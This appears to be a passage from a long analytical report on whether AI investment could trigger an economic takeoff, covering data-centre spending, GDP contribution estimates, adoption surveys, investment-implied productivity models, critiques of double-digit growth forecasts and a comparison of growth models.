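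Capital Economics, a research firm, also expects data-centre construction to slow, but mainly for financial reasons. Its chief North America economist, Stephen Brown, told CBS News that if current spending continues, the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s, which he considers very unlikely. That is barely more than half of Van Nieuwerburgh's figure, so revenue may fall short of even a much lower requirement.

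### Whether high returns raise the limits

An optimist could reply that none of these limits is fixed. If AI is profitable enough, savers will lend more, manufacturers will build more factories, and towns will accept data centres in return for tax revenue or cheaper electricity. *GATE* makes this argument mathematically, since its planner spends more whenever the expected return is high enough.

The evidence supports the argument best for finance. Large cloud companies' borrowing is on course to more than double in a year, and the four largest spenders raised their combined spending plans by around $80 billion between January and July. Google's cloud revenue also rose by 103 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's by 39 percent and Microsoft's Azure revenue by 48 percent. But some cloud customers are AI developers who pay with investors' money, so this revenue is only partial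 evidence that AI creates enough value to repay its cost.

Borrowing has also become more expensive as the build-out has grown, because investors want higher returns on the companies' bonds. Combined spending plans fell slightly in October after rising earlier in the year. Caballero's model predicts rising interest rates in the middle of a boom, whether or not the boom succeeds. In his model, rates fall only after the economy has passed the threshold, which is too late to help finance the transition.

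The argument that high prices will relieve physical shortages is more convincing over five years than over one. High profits have attracted other chip suppliers, including Google, whose own AI chips could bring in $75 billion of sales in 2027, according to Business Standard. But higher prices cannot shorten every step of building a factory or a transmission line. They may not win over opponents of data centres at all, because they encourage more of the construction those opponents object to.

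Forecasters already expect these limits to slow the growth of spending over the next few years. Capital Economics expects hyperscalers to spend about $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of 25 percent after a doubling the year before. Bank of America's forecast for 2027 goes as high as $1.163 trillion, which would leave the companies about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Wang and Chen cite a supply-based Goldman Sachs model in which yearly AI investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or by about 16 percent a year. At that rate, if GDP grew by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, AI investment would take about seven years to double as a share of output, whereas the five largest spenders are nearly doubling their spending in 2026 alone.

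## What spending and output data show so far

In 2026, the United States looks much like an economy in a build-out phase. Spending on AI hardware is growing fast and more people use AI at work, but there is little sign of higher productivity. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note based on public data on investment, adoption, jobs and output. However, an ordinary investment boom would look similar at this point, even if it later disappointed investors.

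### Why the headline figures disagree

Published figures for AI's weight in the American economy range from 0.3 to 92 percent because they measure different things. The simplest measure is gross spending. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Forbes' *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* lists several investment firms' estimates for 2026, all between 2 and 2.5 percent of GDP.

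A claim that AI spending makes up 20 percent of GDP is too high by a factor of at least eight. Twenty percent of GDP is more than $6 trillion a year, while *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts all American private fixed investment at about $5.5 trillion. The error may come from the national-accounts study by Carpinelli and colleagues, which found that technology investment supplied around 20 percent of GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, after subtracting imports. (Their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15 percent.) It may also come from Wachter and Wachter's projection that AI infrastructure will make up 19 percent of private fixed investment in 2027.

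A small category of spending can account for most of a year's growth. Suppose output is 1,000 and rises by 11, while technology investment rises from 40 to 50. Investment then accounts for 91 percent of growth but only about 5 percent of output. If 7 of the 10 extra units are imported, the net contribution is 3 units, or 27 percent of growth. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by Furman that, like the 91 percent figure, does not subtract imports. In that calculation, information-processing equipment and software were 4 percent of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth.

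Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025, but just under 0.3 points after subtracting imports. Net of imports, it added 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Consumer spending added 1.7 and 2.4 points in those two quarters, so AI investment was not the main source of growth.

The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that a Chinese research team projects investment by large cloud companies will add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth in 2026. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest spenders will raise capital spending that year by about $375 billion, or 1.2 percent of GDP. The two numbers are close, so the team appears to have counted the whole increase, including imports and perhaps data centres in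 other countries.

The table brings the main measures together.

| Measure | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gross spending | 2.5% of GDP | 2026 |
| Gross spending above its earlier trend | 1.3% of GDP | third quarter of 2026 |
| Contribution to growth before imports | nearly 1.3 points | 2026 |
| Contribution to growth after imports | 0.2 to 0.6 points | first three quarters of 2025 |
| Effect on the level of GDP | 0.3% | third quarter of 2026 |

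Spending directly adds to growth only while it is rising. If it jumps from 2 to 3 percent of GDP and stays there, its direct contribution disappears after the first year, even though companies are still building data centres. Spending may soon level off in this way. Morgan Stanley expects capital spending by the large cloud companies and their newer competitors to rise from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027, but only to $1.77 trillion in 2028, according to 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report. If all of this spending took place in the United States and three quarters of it went on imports, its direct contribution to growth would fall from about 0.5 percentage points in 2027 to 0.1 in 2028.

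### Furman's simulation of the boom

Furman estimated the effect on the level of GDP using FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve's staff has used since 1996. He compared the economy with one in which spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction had kept to its 2015–2022 trend. This spending rose above the trend in mid-2024 and exceeded it by 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

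Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes to imports, so American producers receive only about 0.3 percent of GDP. In the simulation, GDP is also about 0.3 percent higher, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points lower. Construction workers and suppliers spend part of what they earn, but the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to contain inflation, which reduces spending on housing and other things people buy with borrowed money. These effects roughly cancel out.

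Adding the rise in AI companies' share prices doubles the effect on GDP to about 0.6 percent, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. If the data-centre boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. By this estimate, the end of the boom alone would not cause a recession.

The result depends heavily on the share of imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, estimates that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, according to 金融界. At that share, American producers would receive 0.65 percent of GDP, twice as much as in Furman's simulation. The result also depends on which spending is counted. The S&P Global economists Panday and Gruenwald included software, research and power construction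 as well, and found that GDP was already about 0.5 percent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on the earlier trend.

Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI or the new equipment. It covers only the demand effect, so it could not show a feedback phase even if one had begun. People in the simulation also form their expectations from past economic data, whereas the planner in *GATE* invests based on what AI will do later.

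Other investment has weakened during the boom. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Construction of offices, factories and other business buildings, excluding data centres and power, fell by 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs. Higher interest rates may explain part of this decline. Former Federal Reserve governor Randy Kroszner told Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026) that raising interest rates by another half point would probably not slow AI investment, so the burden falls mostly on other borrowers.

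### Prices, adoption and productivity

Rising prices are further evidence that the boom has so far added more to demand than to capacity. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs have risen enough to affect overall inflation. For example, 金融界 reports that prices in a category of consumer goods that includes computers, software and audio equipment rose by nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 percent a year for three years. In November, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said the build-out was raising inflation and that productivity gains might lower it "in the future", according to CNA's *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*.

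Higher input prices also affect when a takeoff happens, because the earlier calculations assume that compute gets 15 percent cheaper each year. Soto and colleagues show that leading chips have become much cheaper per unit of processing power, but AI servers also need memory. If memory stays expensive, the same investment share buys less compute than those calculations assume.

Surveys of AI adoption differ even more than the spending figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau found about 18 percent of American firms using AI at the end of 2025, while 41 percent of workers said in November that they used generative AI for work. Other surveys of companies found adoption rates of 58 to 78 percent. Question wording explains some of the gap, and so does whether firms are weighted by number of workers, because large firms are more likely to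 use AI. For example, if 9 of 90 firms with 5 workers each and 8 of 10 firms with 500 workers each use AI, 17 percent of firms have adopted it, but they employ 74 percent of all workers.

AI use is still shallow by these measures. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI little or not at all, and that only about 10 percent of workers use it every day. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot*, a Swedish article about a San Francisco Fed analysis, reports that workers use AI in just under 6 percent of working hours, and that AI has added about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. These two figures are consistent, since a 20 percent productivity gain in those hours would raise productivity across the economy by about 1.2 percent, or 0.4 points a year over three years.

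American productivity growth has recently picked up by more than that, but Carollo and colleagues attribute the rise mostly to causes that predate generative AI and consider AI's effect small so far. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that executives see larger gains than their companies' measured results show. The executives may be too optimistic, or official data may be missing new intangible assets, as the J-curve implies.

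The effects on employment are small and concentrated among young workers. 金融界 reports that Carollo and colleagues cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, mostly because firms hired fewer of them. These occupations account for a limited share of total employment, so the change barely affects national figures. It is also weak evidence about the feedback phase, because firms can replace beginners without producing much more.

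### What companies must believe to spend this much

Wachter and Wachter try to get around the lack of productivity data by asking what gains would justify the investment. In their model, the economy has an AI sector and a non-AI sector, each with the production function

Y = z^(1−a)·K^a

Here z is the sector's productivity and a is one third. A boom multiplies z in the AI sector by m. Companies invest until another dollar of capital earns exactly its required return, so after the boom they want m times as much capital as before.

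The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022. If this only replaced old equipment and a quarter of the stock wears out each year, they owned $155 billion/0.25, or $620 billion, of capital. The model assumes that companies expand to the desired stock in the first year after the boom and then replace losses for three years. Their investment between 2024 and 2027 is then

620·(m − 1) + 0.25·620 + 3·0.25·m·620 billion dollars

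The first term is investment in expansion, the second is replacement of the old stock's losses in the first year, and the third is replacement of the larger stock's losses over the next three years. Wachter and Wachter expect actual investment to total $2,452 billion, which gives m = 2.7, so the companies are spending as if productivity in the AI sector had risen by 170 percent.

This factor is sensitive to the inputs. With depreciation of 10 percent instead of 25, it falls to 1.9, because the companies would have started with much more capital. The total includes an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027, a year for which no company has issued formal guidance. If spending in 2027 matched 2026, the factor would be 2.4. If the return that investors require had fallen from 15 to 10 percent, companies would want 22 percent more capital even without a boom, which would lower the factor to 2.2. Wachter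 and Wachter think required returns have, if anything, risen.

Before the boom, the AI sector produced about 3 percent of GDP. Multiplying its output by 2.7 adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030, a little over 1 percentage point a year. The higher scenarios come from also assuming a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. The table's GDP gain and AI share for one further boom follow from the paper's equations and an initial share of about 3 percent.

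| Further booms | Probability | AI-sector productivity (before the boom = 1) | Extra GDP | AI share of output | AI capital after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.7 | 5% | 8% | $1.8 trillion |
| One | 50% | 7.2 | about 20% | about 19% | $4.7 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 19 | 58% | 39% | $12.8 trillion |

For two further booms, the paper's introduction gives a gain of about 40 percent instead of 58. That matches the equations if companies have not yet expanded their capital after the second boom. Even 40 percent within four years would be fast enough for a takeoff, but that result comes from the assumed 50 percent chances, not from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

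After 2030, they put the chance of another boom at 4 percent a year. They base this on share prices, which are about 94 times yearly dividends. By their calculation, prices that high imply that dividends will grow by 7 percent a year after inflation. But American companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares. If total payments were 3 percent of share prices, rather than the 1.06 percent paid in dividends, the same method would give payment growth of about 5 percent a year and a 3 percent yearly chance of a boom. With no further booms before 2030 and a 4 percent yearly chance afterwards, GDP is on average 30 percent above its old path by 2050, a large gain that nevertheless adds only about 1 percentage point a year to growth.

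The most obvious objection is that companies may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter accept that the method shows what managers believe about productivity, not what has happened to it. If customers proved unwilling to pay for more AI, the investments would lose money and the estimated GDP gains would shrink.

Companies may also invest mainly to keep up with their rivals. Suppose five equal firms each expect to double their market share, which they cannot all do. Each doubles its capital, so the method gives a factor of 2 even if nobody expects AI to improve. In reply, Wachter and Wachter apply the method to each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor, and get factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a single company's investment doesn't show whether it expects better technology or fewer competitors.

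Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, considers the scenario without further booms the most useful for decisions and treats the others as unlikely extremes. It also notes that the factor could be too low if companies want more compute than they can get. Another weakness of the model is that all three scenarios assume extra AI output keeps its full value however much there is. If weak links held output back, a 170 percent rise in AI-sector productivity would add less than 5 percent to GDP.

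### Signs that a feedback phase has begun

Three observations would help distinguish a feedback phase from an ordinary boom: AI's share of income rising even as AI becomes cheaper, productivity growing faster in industries that use AI, and AI revenue at least covering the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Revenue alone would not be enough, because an industry can be profitable without changing the rest of the economy.

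AI's share of income is still very small. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $100 billion a year equals 0.3 percent of American GDP, although some of their customers are abroad and other companies also sell AI. If it tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach about 2.5 percent of GDP, close to the share that ordinary computers earn. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Pinheiro 2026), a Cleveland Fed working paper, also estimates that AI's weight in American production is still small. In its model, greater reliance on AI reduces output while AI is scarce, but a fall in AI's price raises output. A rising income share is therefore a good sign only if the price of AI is also falling.

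Productivity outside the AI sector shows no clear acceleration yet. Soto and colleagues compare industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the differences between groups have been fairly stable. A widening gap would be stronger evidence that AI is raising productivity, though the most exposed industries could pull ahead for other reasons.

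One study does find a large effect, according to Swedroe's *AI Is Growing the Pie — But Not Sharing It Equally*. The economists Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis compared American industries by state from 2017 to 2024 and found that industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI had 7 to 10 percent higher output by 2024. Workers received only about 29 percent of the gains, which would leave more income for owners to reinvest. But the effect appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT, when few firms had generative AI tools. Many exposed industries could also switch easily to remote work during the pandemic, which may explain part of their higher output.

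AI revenue does not yet appear to cover replacement investment. Adding each year's spending to Wachter and Wachter's $620 billion gives the five largest companies about $1.4 trillion of capital at the end of 2026. At 25 percent depreciation, they would have to spend about $360 billion in 2027 to maintain it, more than three times the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of this capital serves other businesses, such as Amazon's warehouses, and companies also earn money from AI through advertising and cloud services. On the other hand, companies have to cover electricity and staff from their revenue before they can buy new chips.

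Carpinelli and colleagues are more optimistic because of the one-year payback at list prices. They expect that within a few quarters, income from new data centres will add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. Operators can also move older chips to less demanding work, which extends the chips' useful life.

List prices seem to be a poor guide to what the average rack earns. By the same calculation as above, the five companies owned about $900 billion of capital at the end of 2025. If half of it were AI racks rented at the lowest list price, the racks would earn about $660 billion a year. The three largest public clouds earned about $350 billion in the four quarters to September 2025, probably mostly from conventional services. Much of the AI equipment must therefore have been in use for the companies' own work, earning less than list price, or not yet switched on.

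## How soon takeoff could come: the argument and its critics

The data so far fit both a coming takeoff and an ordinary investment boom, so predictions for the next 10 to 15 years depend on an argument about what happens next. People in the AI industry often predict very fast growth within that time. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes that the coming decade could see 30 percent or more. Elon Musk's guess is smaller and will be easier to check, since he expects AI to raise American growth from about 2 percent to 4 percent in 2027 (The Tribune, *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*).

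### Five premises behind double-digit growth

Double-digit growth within 15 years requires the build-out to continue and compute to substitute for human labour. Firms must also adopt AI quickly, demand and complementary inputs must keep pace, and the owners of AI must reinvest their returns. The earlier example in which AI labour doubles every year gives a rough idea of the delay if one of these conditions isn't met. In that example, growth passes 6 percent in year 8 and 10 percent in year 9.

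Companies' own plans are the best evidence that the build-out will continue, since the four largest spenders intend to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. But in January 2026 the International Monetary Fund warned that investment and financial markets could fall if people lowered their expectations of AI's effect on productivity, according to PYMNTS's *IMF Sees Threat to World Economy if AI Falls Short*. The Tribune reports that leaders of AI companies have called for slower model development, and that the brokerage Dolat Capital is concerned this could make investors wait longer for returns while infrastructure spending stays high. If growth in the compute stock fell to about 20 percent a year after year 5 of the example, takeoff would come 17 years later, though software that became three times as efficient every year would more than make up for the slower growth.

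*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, supports the claim that compute will become labour. They find that many objections to explosive growth include no calculation of how far a bottleneck would hold growth down, and that some are made without seriously considering AI that can flexibly replace people across many tasks. Even so, they call explosive growth "far from certain". One reason for doubt is that many jobs combine tasks in ways that are hard to automate, and physical work needs robots as well as chips.

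In the example, takeoff would still come in year 8 even if AI could replace nobody until year 5, as long as developers kept building, because AI adds only 2 percent to output in the first five years. Investors would have to fund the building in those years without the revenue AI would have brought in. A permanent limit on what AI can do would matter far more than such a delay. Jones and Tonetti estimate that unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by a little under a fifth at their preferred elasticity. Spread over ten years, that adds less than 2 percentage points a year to growth, so takeoff would not come until machines could also do physical work.

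Adoption could be quick because a firm can subscribe to an AI service without buying much equipment. In the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, a poll of economists, Daron Acemoglu gives the main counterargument, which is that it takes time to perfect applications and then to adopt them in complex organisations. How long this would delay takeoff depends on the form slow adoption takes. If firms always used a tenth of the AI labour available, takeoff would come only 3.3 years later, because AI labour doubles every year and 3.3 doublings make up a tenfold gap. If the amount firms could absorb grew by 30 percent a year instead of doubling, AI labour in use would match human labour after 26 years instead of ten.

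There is some precedent for demand and complementary inputs keeping pace with very fast growth. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. He also argues that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again with the industrial revolution. But catching-up countries could copy existing technology and sell to richer customers abroad, and the world as a whole can do neither. If construction, for example, were essential to output and its capacity grew by only 5 percent a year, output growth would eventually be limited to about that rate. Double-digit growth would then require automating construction or finding a way to do without it.

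Trammell and Korinek find that, under their assumptions, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration, which supports the premise about reinvestment. In the earlier calculation, halving the share of output spent on compute delays the start of self-sustaining growth by about two years and then roughly halves the growth rate.

Reinvestment in research may also yield less over time. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites research showing that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth in income per person constant. That requires effort to grow by 5.5 percent a year, which is hard to sustain with human researchers. If the number of AI researchers doubled annually, they would easily exceed that rate, unless experiments or data limited their work.

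Moll and Imas stress that the assumptions behind double-digit growth must all hold at once. If five independent assumptions each had a 72 percent chance of being true, all five would be true only about 20 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities this way would make takeoff look less likely than it is, however, because these assumptions are related. For example, quick adoption brings in revenue that keeps the build-out going, and AI that can replace people can also help build power plants. Several of the assumptions can also fail partly and delay takeoff by only a few years.

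### Why Moll and Imas expect slower growth

Moll and Imas think the explosion in AI capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, and they accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion in output as well. Their argument is about how quickly this can happen in practice. They consider growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They present that baseline as an illustration with enormous uncertainty, not a forecast.

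Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. This is a useful check on claims about sustained growth, but it is less useful for dating a takeoff, because an average within their range can include the start of one. For example, output could rise by 58 percent in ten years, an average of 4.7 percent a year, with growth reaching 21 percent in the last year.

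Their first argument against double-digit growth is that AI will take time to diffuse. They expect it to affect growth with "long and variable lags", because fast growth requires automation across the whole economy and not only in a few industries. They suggest that people in the AI industry may expect too much by extrapolating from their own surroundings.

When automation makes goods cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their income on them, so further growth in those goods adds less to GDP. Suppose automated goods make up 40 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, while everything else stays constant. At first, they add 12 percentage points to GDP growth. The table shows what happens as automated goods become more plentiful, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between automated and other goods.

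| Years | Output of automated goods | Relative price | Share of spending (%) | Contribution to growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 12 |
| 2.6 | 2 | 1/4 | 25 | 7.5 |
| 8.8 | 10 | 1/100 | 6 | 1.9 |

Total output is 56 percent higher after nearly nine years, an average of about 5 percent a year. In this example, growth still reaches double digits, but falling prices soon end it. Moll and Imas's argument rules out even a short surge only if automation also spreads slowly.

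Some spending may never move to automated goods. In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human helped produce them. Patel questions whether people serving other people can ever be a large part of the economy if machines can do everything else. His doubt has some force, because GDP also includes machines that firms build to make more machines.

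But owners will keep building machines only if they expect someone to buy the output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay in Imas's newsletter, imagines an economy that produces only fish and coconuts. The owners of the nets and ladders already eat as much of both as they want. If fishing is automated, the workers move to harvesting coconuts, still earn wages and can buy more fish. If the coconut harvest is then automated too, the workers have no wages to buy the extra food, and the owners don't want it. Demand would recover if workers received transfers or if there were new products the owners wanted. The example assumes only two goods and no other use for wealth, so it shows how demand could fail but not how likely that is.

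Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks could destroy economic value, and they doubt that AI research will make technology grow explosively. They note that GDP may miss part of AI's benefit. If it does, people could become much better off without a takeoff appearing in the official figures.

The main response to Moll so far is a wager made before his essay appeared. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak excludes a rebound from a recession. At these odds, betting on fast growth breaks even if its probability is 20 percent. MacAskill's side may need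 a higher probability to find the wager attractive, though, because extra money would matter less in a world where they won.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether a takeoff comes later. If the doubling example began in 2026, Moll and Ho would win the bet a year before the takeoff. Growth would be about 4 percent in 2033, pass 6 percent in 2034 and pass 15 percent in 2036.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

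Moll and Imas support their case by pointing out that only the extreme scenario in Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth. Korinek and colleagues, who built the model, assign no probabilities to its three scenarios, so single-digit growth in the other two is not evidence that slow growth is more likely.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Labour's share of income in 2030 (%) |
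|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | 59 |
| Substantial | +8.3% | 56 |
| Extreme | +32% | 45 |

In the substantial scenario, the economy grows at about twice its normal rate, which is still below the 6 percent that counts as a takeoff here. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In all three scenarios, almost all the effect comes after 2027.

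Korinek and colleagues assume how the share of tasks AI affects, its use on those tasks and the savings from each use will change over time. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks in 2030 and firms use it for 40 percent of the work in those tasks, so it performs 12 percent of all the work that people did before. The model then calculates the effects on output, wages and employment. The timing of the growth surge therefore comes from the assumed paths of capability and adoption.

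Compute investment is also an assumption. The model has a single kind of capital, which includes chips along with buildings and machines, and its supply rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. This assumption strongly affects the results because, in the substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by only about 3 percent, and most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock about 14 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

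The extreme scenario needs much more capital. GDP is much larger, and capital's share of income rises from 40 to 55 percent. Combined with the supply rule, that implies a capital stock about 56 percent larger than without AI, or roughly $66 trillion of extra capital by 2030. By comparison, Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the American data-centre build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. The comparison is imperfect because the model's capital includes much more than data centres and some of the money can come from abroad. Still, the extreme scenario assumes away most of the difficulty of financing and building that much so quickly.

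The model makes cautious assumptions about technological progress. AI speeds up research mainly by raising GDP, of which research receives a fixed share. Even in the extreme scenario, this extra spending raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, and would raise it by about 10 percent in the long run if it continued. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics and cannot produce the self-reinforcing research explosion that Davidson and colleagues simulate. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which presents the scenarios to the public, reports that more than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate AI's effect on technological progress. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Some also wanted Anthropic to say more clearly that the model omits the effect of data-centre construction on demand.

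### What economists and AI experts expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to rapid progress, meaning AI that outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The next table shows each group's median forecast of annual US GDP growth.

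| Group | 2025–29 (%) | 2025–29 with rapid AI progress (%) | 2045–49 (%) | 2045–49 with rapid AI progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

None of these medians reaches 6 percent, but respondents were far from certain. For 2045–49, assuming rapid progress, the median economist gave an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent, while the median AI expert's range extended to 9.3 percent.

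The economists expected moderate growth partly because of infrastructure, according to a Forecasting Research Institute post with the same title. Some argued that shortages of energy and chips, and the years needed to build data centres, power plants and robotic factories, cap growth. Others thought spending on data centres and computing would not raise GDP much until productivity improved, which is the same delay as in the build-out phase. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

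The survey is weaker evidence about a takeoff in the 2030s than the medians suggest. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecast covers the years before that and the later one begins 15 years afterwards. If rapid progress caused a decade of fast growth that weak links then ended, growth could be back near 3.5 percent by 2045, and the published medians would not show the surge. The economists who answered were also younger and had fewer top publications than all those Karger and colleagues invited, though reweighting for experience and region changed the results little.

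*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), by the economist Tom Cunningham, collects published estimates of how many percentage points AI adds to annual growth. These estimates span a much wider range.

| Source | Added growth (points a year) | Main assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | Firms profitably automate 4.6 percent of tasks in ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Firms automate 23 percent of exposed tasks |
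| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | Most businesses adopt AI |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | AI automates all work within 20 years |
| *GATE* | 30 | Enough compute automates every task |

The entries do not all measure the same thing. Acemoglu estimates total factor productivity, Goldman Sachs estimates output per worker, and the *GATE* figure is world output growth in a default run. Cunningham quotes Erdil, who helped build *GATE*, as saying that he does not expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that the gap between a forecast of 0.1 extra points of growth a year and a forecast of 30 approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

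Acemoglu's estimate stays low even under much more optimistic assumptions about AI. He starts with the 20 percent of tasks exposed to AI, then assumes that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of those and save 27 percent of labour costs on each. If all three inputs were twice as large, AI would still add only about 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth. A takeoff would require a far larger increase in the share of tasks automated, or a feedback that his calculation leaves out.

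Researchers disagree about why forecasts differ so much. According to Karger and colleagues, Cunningham thinks people mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. In their own survey, however, most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI. The table of medians partly supports their finding, because AI experts and economists expect different growth for 2045–49 even in the same rapid scenario.

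More discussion may not settle the disagreement over takeoff. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. After they exchanged arguments, the superforecasters' median fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent. The essay concludes that the arguments on both sides are too weak to overcome people's starting beliefs.

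### Where the models' dates come from

Economic models could narrow the disagreement if they derived the date of takeoff from known costs and investment behaviour, but each model imposes at least part of the timing. A date is imposed if the modeller chooses when AI gains the necessary abilities or how fast people adopt it, and derived if it follows from how quickly the economy builds compute and how AI output feeds back into growth. In the table, takeoff again means growth above 6 percent, and the numbers under "substitution" are elasticities between tasks.

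| Model | Compute investment | Substitution | Feedback | Takeoff | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma's Agent World | Fixed at 0.3 to 10% of output | AI replaces people perfectly | Reinvestment and research | Usually after 2035 | Derived, but AI that can do whole jobs in 2025 is imposed |
| *GATE*, default run | Chosen by a planner, 24% of output at first | 0.61 | Strong reinvestment, weak research | 2027 | Derived from an imposed compute requirement for automation |
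| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Part of all capital, on an assumed supply schedule | 0.5 | Weak research | By 2030 | Imposed through capability and adoption |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast version | No separate path; machines improve at an assumed rate | 0.3 | Automation produces ideas for more automation | By 2030 | Derived from an imposed rate of improvement |
| Davidson and colleagues | Higher output pays for more research | Software research fully automated, other sectors 5% | Reinvestment and research | Singularity within six years of the start | Interval derived, start imposed |
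| Korinek and Suh | No separate path; automation advances at an assumed rate | Below 1 | Machines relieve the shortage of labour | As full automation approaches, after 5 or 20 years | Imposed |
| DICE-AI | Chosen by a planner | AI raises capital's share of income | Faster technological progress, but ideas get harder to find | None by 2100 | Largely imposed through the choice of parameters |
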